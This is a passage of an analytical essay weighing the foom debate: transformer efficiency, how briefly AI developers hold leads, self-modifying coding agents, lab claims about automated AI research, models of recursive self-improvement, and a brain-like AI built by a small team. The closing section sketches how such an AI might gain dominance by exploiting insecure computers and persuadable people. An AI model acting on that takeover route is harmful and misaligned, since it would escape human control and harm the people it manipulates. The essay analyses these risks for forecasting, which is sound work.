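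This is stronger evidence against another of Hanson's claims. He wrote in 2014 that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another, but the transformer did, at least at large scale. Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view of intelligence, and the transformer seems to be one.

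The transformer also bears on Hanson's expectation that capable software would be complex. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he quotes a critic who thought deep learning had shown the opposite, since training a single system for the whole task works better than assembling it from parts. Hanson answered that even the best current systems had a lot of structure, and that more capable ones would need more. Developers have since used the transformer for text, images and speech, so one fairly simple architecture works for a wider range of tasks than his argument would suggest. But those systems also learned from huge amounts of data, which fits his view that a capable mind needs a great deal of content.

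The transformer was a large change in design, but it did not cause a sudden jump in ability. The 352-fold gain in efficiency, about eight and a half doublings, came only at a scale that took six years of rising budgets to reach. Google did not suddenly move far ahead of the rest of the world in 2017. A foom would need a change that greatly increased ability almost at once, on hardware the project already had.

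A single large step can even look like steady progress. Suppose a laboratory keeps the same transformer design for years but trains a new model each year with about four times as much computing as the last, which matches the historical trend. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency would seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs. It wouldn't improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because the design hasn't changed. Hanson explains steady economic growth by the small size of most innovations, but in AI a smooth curve could instead come from one big innovation and a growing budget.

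### Could rivals copy it?

A large step leads to dominance only if other projects cannot take it too. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the two men's predictions, collects their arguments about this. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought AI projects differed so much in design that an improvement to one would be very hard to transfer to another. He thought that even AIs with the same design would have trouble sharing what they had learned. If two of them saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of an apple, and their later thoughts about apples would in effect be in different languages. He therefore expected that an AI's improvements to its own mind would not spread to other AIs, much as the species barrier had kept human improvements from spreading to chimpanzees.

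Hanson thought the variety was typical of a young technology. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes before most people settled on what worked best. He expected AI designs to converge in the same way, which would make sharing easier.

The transformer's history supports Hanson. Vaswani and colleagues published the method and released their code, and other companies adopted it, including OpenAI for its GPT models. A better transformer can now help with many kinds of task, and developers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that developers can sometimes average the weights of two related networks and get a sensible mixture, which would be surprising if each network stored its knowledge in a form that only it could use.

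The transformer also shows that copying an advance doesn't require compatible designs. Rivals read about the idea and trained new networks from scratch, because adding attention to a finished LSTM wouldn't have given them a modern language model. Competitors can build another mind of the better kind even if Yudkowsky is right that parts from one mind won't fit into another.

The transformer is weaker evidence about an AI that redesigns itself in secret. Google chose to publish the design, so we don't know how long others would have taken to find it on their own. People also understood it well enough to describe it in a short paper, while an AI's changes to itself might be much harder to understand, even for someone who had stolen a copy. But a thief could run a working copy without understanding it, so the program itself would have to stay secret, as well as the ideas behind it.

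### How long leads last

Recent figures show that AI developers have stayed close together. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

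Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind the leading models. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed by an average of three months. By May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Lambert (2026) stresses in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that an average can hide important differences. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag, of six to seven months, for cyberattack and defence skills in a comparison from October 2026. Those skills would matter more than most in an attempt to seize power, so the overall figure probably understates how far behind rivals are in the skills that matter for such an attempt.

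The index has other limits as evidence about leakage. It omits models that companies use only internally, and rivals may catch up through their own research or by spending more, without copying. Still, if developers could easily keep a decisive advantage to themselves, we would expect the models they sell to hold leads longer than seven weeks.

A short lead matters more when the leader is improving quickly, as with the head starts in Hanson's growth forecast. If one system doubled its capability every week, it would be 128 times ahead of a rival that had not improved after seven weeks, and more than 100,000 times ahead after four months. So the 2026 figures are good evidence against a lasting monopoly at the current pace of progress, but they aren't good evidence against one during a foom.

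### Who predicted better?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also scores some of both men's claims where strong evidence had appeared in the 15 or so years since the debate began.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc's hand-written knowledge lead to capable AI? | Almost certainly not | It was promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI or software copies of brains? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
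| Could AIs easily share what they learn? | No | Yes, as designs converged | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one AI help others? | Rarely | Increasingly | Hanson |
| What would matter more for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |

Overall, Hanson did a little better, though a reader who weighed the topics differently could call it anything from a tie to a clear win. Yudkowsky's worst miss was his guess that an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human. AI progress has since depended heavily on vast increases in computing power.

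The last row is less one-sided than the retrospective suggests. In 2011 Hanson gave new architectures only a small part of the credit for recent successes in AI. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 budgets, an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much computing to match a transformer. The new algorithm made extra hardware far more useful, and most of its benefit would never have appeared without that hardware, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two mattered more.

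None of these questions tests whether a foom can happen. Someone who was wrong about desktop computers could still be right that a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself explosively. The two failed predictions about sharing are more relevant, because Yudkowsky used them to argue that the gains would stay local.

In a written discussion in September 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his arguments require, so a foom might begin at a lower level of ability than he could confidently predict. He also distinguished the foom from an earlier period in which ability rises quickly just because developers use larger networks or train them for longer. He thought this earlier rise could carry a system over the threshold for self-improvement.

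The transformer makes such a route easier to imagine, since it let developers make AI much more capable without any self-improvement. But a system that reached the threshold this way would already be one of the most expensive programs ever built, and its owner's rivals would probably have something nearly as good. Such a system would be far from the cheap, weak AI Hanson described in 2014, and much closer to the path on which Yudkowsky allowed for years of work before the critical point.

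## AI systems that do AI research

Developers now use language models, which the transformer's inventors didn't have, to write much of the code for new models, so AI has begun to supply some of the feedback that the foom scenario needs. How far this can go depends partly on which parts of an AI system the AI can change. The easiest part to change is the program that gives a language model instructions and tools and sets how many attempts it makes at a task. The model's training code, architecture and weights are harder to change, and researchers often have to train a new model to find out whether a change worked.

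### A program that rewrites its own tools

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. For a real AI system, such proofs are practically impossible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with trial. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. The archive begins with one agent, and the system repeats the same cycle:

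1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the likeliest choices, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code, which creates a new agent.
3. In the main experiment, the new agent tries 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
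4. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test built from open-source software projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Later agents could view and replace part of a file instead of the whole, and make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

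The team also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every new one. Its agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. So the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents too, which makes this a clearer case of recursive self-improvement than EURISKO. But the team deliberately started with a simple agent, which left obvious improvements to find. The best agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent and fell short of the best commercial ones.

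The system could not change the language model's weights, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version might train its own model, but they left this out because of the cost and complexity. When they put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside the best program, it scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent inside the original program. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose only from 23 to 33 per cent. A better program can therefore help more than one model, but how much it helps depends on the model.

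A run took about two weeks. With two agents in development at a time, each new agent took roughly eight hours. That would be fast enough for a foom if the gains were large and continued.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. Unlike natural selection, this kind of search can be designed to favour changes that bring benefits many generations later.

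### Faster code for training

AlphaEvolve can improve the code that trains the language models inside it. A user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, which can be poor, and an evaluator that scores any program automatically. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the better programs found so far. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system runs and scores the resulting programs and adds only the best correct ones to its collection, while keeping some variety among them.

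Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system made one important routine in Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut the model's training time by 1 per cent. The routine must therefore have taken up only about 5 per cent of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. By the earlier reasoning about the optimising compiler, if training that is 1 per cent faster brings the next such discovery 1 per cent sooner, feedback raises the total gain from 1 per cent to about 1.01 per cent.

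Google still has good reason to want such savings. Another of AlphaEvolve's discoveries frees 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity worldwide. With AlphaEvolve, speeding up a software routine takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why a series of gains like these may stall. If training has two equally costly steps and AI can improve only one, making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 per cent. Making it ten times cheaper again cuts the remaining total by only 8 per cent. They call this pattern a growth spurt. Some steps may also already be close to maximum efficiency.

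AlphaEvolve also needs people to define what counts as better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians worked with it, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. Google also didn't have the idea to itself for long. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), published six months after AlphaEvolve was announced, lists three open-source systems of the same general kind.

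None of these discoveries was a new architecture comparable to the transformer. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who reviewed the evidence in September 2026, found that AI was clearly helping researchers and that powerful models could train and improve smaller ones. He had not yet seen clear evidence of more autonomous self-improvement, although the Chinese company Alibaba had just made strong claims of it.

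### What the laboratories report

Researchers at the leading laboratories also use language models for everyday programming and experiments. Most figures on this come from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, and outsiders can check few of them.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so they use the company's own records. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark also compared the next steps that human researchers chose in a research project with those chosen by Anthropic's AI, Claude. Claude's choices were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, whereas the 2025 models had only matched the researchers.

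Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at the company cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research as a whole significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

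All these figures could be accurate. If AI makes half of the work eight times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times as fast.

In September, Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research AI carries out. It divided the work of developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). In August, AI completed 26 per cent of the work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Naam adds that AI took part in or led more than 90 per cent of the tasks but completed none entirely on its own. Anthropic published only the totals, so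 outsiders cannot see which tasks they cover or check the ratings.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, a 6 September post, that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) explains that this system would choose its own research questions and need less supervision. For now, people decide what to do and divide the work among several agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI's headline figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

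These results depend heavily on human direction. Naam found in OpenAI's data that, without someone stepping in, its models completed only 86 per cent of the shortest tasks (those that would take a person less than 15 minutes). If an eight-hour job consisted of 32 such tasks and nobody corrected any mistakes, the models would finish it less than 1 per cent of the time. That estimate is too low if they can catch their own errors. Naam also compared the data with public benchmarks, which suggest that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed at four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. In OpenAI's own research, its models were that reliable only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, though he accepts that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

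There is less evidence from outside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues cite Trehan and Chopra, who studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both judging what was worth doing and doing it. They also cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto, whose reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. In the laboratories' own tests, AI optimised programs better than people who had between 8 and 40 hours to do it, but often failed at complicated debugging.

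### Does research pay for more research?

Even complete automation would not guarantee a foom, because each discovery may take more work than the last. Economists describe this with a ratio, *r*, the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. It equals *λ*/*β* in the research equation given with the reactor. So once AIs do all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

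Tadepalli estimates *r* by comparing two trends. The computing needed for a given result has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and research staff has been growing by a factor of about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so *r* is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates for computer chess (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho), computer vision (Davidson and Houlden), and both vision and language models (Ho and Whitfill). In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4 and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

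| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of these ranges excludes values below 1. Small choices can also move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other. Tadepalli counts only staff as research effort, but laboratories also use a lot of computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort depended equally on staff and on chips growing at that rate, Tadepalli's *r* would fall to 0.9.

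The standard calculation also treats enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must also keep learning tasks that only people could do before. Otherwise, the tasks left to people limit the speed of research.

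In Tadepalli's baseline model, if AI could do 26 per cent of research tasks and had unlimited computing power for them, total research could rise at most 2.2-fold. At 90 per cent, the limit is about 370-fold. Anthropic's 26 per cent is a slightly different measure, because it counts work that AI does under supervision, but the comparison shows why substantial automation may so far have had only a modest effect. The last stages of automation could also matter far more than the first.

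Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share of research is shrinking from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research that people still have to do. The estimate assumes that longer tasks are always harder for AI, but choosing a promising experiment might take a person ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a ten-hour programming job.

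Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect only what researchers have published. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of cases, and knowing its true rate of growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

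### Would computers hold it back?

Tadepalli's model covers only the computers that run AI researchers, not the time those researchers might spend waiting for experiments. If every idea needs a large test and a laboratory can run a hundred tests a month, a million AI researchers can test only a hundred ideas a month. But if they can choose better ideas, or learn as much from smaller tests, extra thinking can partly replace extra computing for tests.

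Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily labour and computing can replace each other in research. With a fixed amount of computing, research can keep growing as labour grows if *σ* is above 1, but it reaches a ceiling if *σ* is below 1.

If labour and computing start out equally important and labour then grows a thousandfold, research effort rises about 330-fold with a *σ* of 2.58 but less than doubles with a *σ* of 0.5.

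Whitfill and Wu inferred *σ* from how laboratories' purchases changed with prices. Their 27 observations covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives the estimate of 2.58, which means the laboratories could easily substitute computing for labour.

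But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at close to full size needed more and more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, each one had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

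So the same data on purchases support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They also had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The exact ratio has little effect on *σ* if it stayed constant, but both results could be wrong if it changed much over the decade.

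A fixed stock of chips could also limit progress because the benefit of a better algorithm can grow with the scale of training, as the transformer's does. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a laboratory has enough computing power to exploit them. An AI could then keep discovering better algorithms, but the models it built would stop improving until someone supplied more chips.

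### How strong is the loop today?

Tadepalli asks what would happen as automation continues. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how strong the feedback is already, by multiplying three numbers:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency from each 1 per cent of extra research effort
- the growth in research effort when AI becomes more capable
- the growth in capability when algorithms become more efficient.

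If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even with no extra staff or computers. They set the first number at about 1 because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index and calculate that gaining one point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

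Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff believed, it rose by 9 per cent per point. The loop's strength, expressed as the product, is then 6.5 × (ln 4)/16, or about 0.56, where 6.5 is their estimate of the third number. This corresponds to *k* in the reactor, so each initial gain would lead to a total gain about 2.3 times as large, including the initial gain.

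Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If productivity only doubled, which is more than Anthropic claimed for its research as a whole in August, the strength would fall to 0.28 and the total to 1.4.

Naam's conclusion sounds much more sceptical. He says the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. But Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives the same range if AI has made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, which would also fit Anthropic's statement that research is significantly faster but not twice as fast. Much of the gap between 0.56 and Naam's range could therefore depend on whether one believes what staff say about their own productivity.

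All these figures are averages over a period, and the feedback seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon. Naam says he could be wrong and wants better data. Tadepalli's *r* of 1.07 is compatible with a weak loop today, because it measures the return on research, not how much of the research AI now does.

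A loop could also become self-sustaining in only some subjects. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. AI might then improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and training other AIs, but slowly at running a business or judging people. This matters for the foom scenario because a system would need more than the ability to make its own code efficient to dominate the world.

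### What if machines did all of it?

On 28 September 2026, GovAI published its report on what might follow if AI automated AI research. Its lead author is Alan Chan, and the other authors include Christoph Winter, Andrew Barto, Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song, Hilary Greaves, Anton Korinek and Sam Manning. In *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) highlights the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and authors from industry, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

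Chan and his co-authors argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions. They think this could compress years of progress into months or less. They also say this is far from certain, because limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or long training runs could any of them prevent it. The authors' seniority gives the warning weight, but some of its main evidence comes from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic report about themselves.

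Naam, like Cunningham and colleagues, asks whether the present loop sustains itself. The GovAI report is mostly about what a sudden, enormous increase in research labour would do, so it conflicts with their work less than it seems to. The effect of such an increase depends heavily on the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. If *σ* matches their higher estimate and *λ* is 0.6, as assumed before, a thousandfold increase in labour would at first make progress about 32 times as fast, so a year's worth would take 11 days. If *σ* is 0.5, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast, so a year's worth would take eight months.

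With the higher estimate, progress could be explosive enough to produce a foom even if *r* were below 1, which means the loop is not self-sustaining. Suppose *r* is 0.8, *β* is 0.75, and efficiency had been tripling each year before automation. The research equation then gives an 11-fold gain in the first month and about a 200,000-fold gain in the first year, although the percentage growth rate falls throughout.

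That calculation leaves out the time it takes to train each new model, which Ord considers crucial, and assumes that efficiency won't reach an upper limit. It also assumes that the thousandfold increase in labour arrives all at once. If automation spreads gradually from easy tasks to hard ones, the labour will increase gradually, and people will see progress speeding up before it reaches its fastest rate.

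Forecasts of when full automation might arrive vary widely. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that progress in the computing power and algorithms behind AI would run at three times its usual pace by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast isn't directly comparable with the other two, because an AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

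GovAI wants governments to place auditors inside the leading AI companies and require the companies to report how far they have automated research, how fast AI is improving and how they divide their research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues ask for much of the same information, because they found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems that do research. OpenAI did say in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the starting figure, so the share could be small. GovAI also suggests that governments prepare ways to limit the speed of AI progress and to stop dangerous experiments.

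GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive one. But OpenAI and Anthropic announced comparable milestones in the same month, so neither was automating its research alone. Both also depend on enormous numbers of chips, which they pay for with revenue and investment. Cunningham and colleagues propose a broader model that treats this funding as a separate feedback loop, in which better AI brings in more money and the money buys more computing and data for the next AI. A cheap project that hid its discoveries would lack that loop, as Hanson argued about UberTool.

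## A brain-like AI built by a small team

A project that could train its AI on a handful of chips would not need the revenue that the leading laboratories do, so it could keep its discoveries to itself. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to make future AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that superintelligence will probably come from such a project. He defends the old idea of a "brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small group finds a new learning method, and its AI goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within two years, or possibly within weeks, in a world otherwise much like today's.

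Byrnes differs from Yudkowsky mainly in thinking that this does not require recursive self-improvement. He thinks an AI that could do excellent AI research would already be just as good at everything else, and that its improvements to itself would only shorten an already short process.

### One learning method for everything

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He believes that the whole cortex runs more or less one learning method, which starts with random connections and learns vision, language and reasoning from experience. The instructions for building the cortex must fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to add to them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people have used the same cortex to farm, do science and build rockets.

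An AI that worked the same way would need much less help from its developers. A person who wants to run a restaurant just learns how, but Byrnes suggests that developers who wanted a language model to run one would probably collect records from successful restaurants or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in.

Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. Imitation quickly brings them up to the level of existing knowledge, but he doubts it can take them far beyond. Children can go beyond the language around them, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a grammatical language without having one to copy. A reader pointed to a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which simulated agents developed simple signals with recognisable meanings. Byrnes answered that those agents weren't language models and hadn't learned by imitation,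 so the result didn't count against his view.

The cortex is proof that some method can do what people do, but that method may not be simple. Another reader noted that even a small genome has room for, say, twenty separate innovations, each hard to find. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and none has led to a working imitation. Byrnes takes this as a sign that an important method is still undiscovered, but it may also mean that the method is hard to discover.

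A brain also achieves little without years of upbringing. One critic knew of brilliant people with hardly any schooling, but of none who grew up without human contact. This resembles Hanson's view that most human ability comes from accumulated culture. Byrnes replied that curious people teach themselves once they have a library or the internet, and he thinks simple simulated tasks plus internet access would be enough for an AI. This is a good reply because people have already put much of their culture online, where even a small project can use it for free.

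### How much hardware it would need

Byrnes guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person could run on something like a single gaming graphics card. He thinks it could even train on one, with about a thousandth of the computing that the largest language models used in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s, a common data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Each can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so ten of them at full speed would finish the training run in 23 days, roughly matching his own estimate of a couple of weeks. A reader estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a lifetime, and said that this much computing cost around $200,000 in 2025. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000.

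These figures rest on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, which other researchers dispute. He rightly says that a new architecture can completely change how performance depends on computing power, citing LSTMs and transformers as an example. But the transformer's advantage was small in small experiments and grew with scale, so it isn't a precedent for the method his scenario requires, which must do extremely well on very little hardware.

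### Why there might be little warning

Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that the same transition takes in *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast based on language models. He thinks the transition would take at most two calendar years, and that a single training run might complete it in a week.

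He expects most of the work to come earlier. Before a brain-like AI can do anything useful that language models can't, it has to master language and reason well. He thinks anything that would stop it from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from doing that. He compares its development with that of AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero. It took a lot of work to build a program that could teach itself to play as well as a skilled person, but very little more to make it far better. Once an AI matched a person, its developers could give it more simulated neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn.

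For similar reasons, he doubts that anyone would sell the AI before it became dangerous. A project this cheap has little need for early revenue, and its engineers would gain more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. The early versions would also look poor next to already capable language models, and outsiders would see an obscure research field with a few enthusiasts.

When all this might happen is much less clear. Byrnes usually says 5 to 25 years, and adds that nobody knows.

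### What his critics expect instead

If such a powerful method exists, somebody would probably have found it by now. Byrnes admits that breakthroughs in potentially very profitable technologies rarely come many years later than they could have. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. These show that people can overlook a simple idea, but few people were searching for a better suitcase. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is more convincing, because mathematicians have long tried to prove this conjecture, which carries a million-dollar prize, and there may still be an elegant proof that nobody has found.

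Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people would see weaker versions first. He expects somebody to get the same method working much less efficiently on a huge cluster of chips more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The cluster version could already automate large parts of AI research. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, or train the system partly by imitation, to get useful results sooner.

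Byrnes suspects that imitation would hinder understanding. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. If part of her brain made her repeat his words whenever the same situation came up, she would probably understand less. But developers have a strong incentive to look for a way to use all that human text, even if the brain's own method doesn't use it.

Greenblatt also examined the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimated that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times as much computing to reach strongly superhuman play as to reach skilled play. If a brain-like AI needed a similar increase, a team with ten H100s would need 300 to 3,000 of them to finish in the same 23 days. With only ten, training would take two to nineteen years. A small team might therefore reach human level first and then lose its lead to a lab with more chips.

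Another objection is that evolution proceeds by small steps, so each part of the brain's learning method must have been useful when it first appeared. Researchers who rediscover the parts one at a time should then get increasingly useful machines. A reader replied that this depends on the order in which they rediscover the parts. Engineers developed the steam engine from simpler engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

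Byrnes argues more convincingly that early versions may well work, but people will notice only once the new AI does something that language models cannot. By then, the project will be nearly finished. If he is right, a rival method can stay obscure for longer as language models improve. But better language models would also make dominance harder, because the new AI would have to overpower a world that already used them.

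*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* questions how much room there is for improvement, arguing that brains are already fairly efficient and that more intelligence takes predictably more computing. One reader objected that the same reasoning would seem to rule out the human lead over other animals. Another expected better software to bring something like a 100-fold gain over 6 to 12 months before progress had to wait for new hardware. The argument for limited improvement weakens Yudkowsky's version, in which the AI keeps finding better designs, more than it weakens Byrnes's. Byrnes's version needs only a design about as good as the brain's, which developers can then speed up and copy.

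A commenter on Byrnes's post saw about a 3 per cent chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s would take an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group had built a powerful AI. They gave about a 10 per cent chance to the broader possibility of a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. They also counted the huge investment in AI as modest evidence against a foom, since people who expected gradual progress had predicted that investment and Yudkowsky had not. They thought this evidence should halve the odds, lowering a 10 per cent chance to about 5 per cent.

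### From ability to dominance

Suppose the small team succeeds. Its AI can now solve problems much better than people can, but so far it controls only a few computers.

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to find many opportunities that nobody has used, such as profitable trades, badly protected computers and people who are easy to persuade. Christiano hopes that earlier, well-behaved AIs will have used these up. Byrnes replies that even if ability rises in five stages, at least one stage will open up enough new opportunities to overwhelm everything that came before. If the total gain were a million-fold, each of five equal stages would be 16-fold. Whether a 16-fold advantage at solving problems is enough to control armies, factories and power stations depends on how the AI could use it.

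Thinking faster is the simplest advantage. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person does almost three years of human thinking in a day. It needs only chips and electricity for work on a computer, but experiments, deliveries and construction take as long as before. A project that requires nine years of human thought and one year of waiting for experiments would take this AI one year and about three days.

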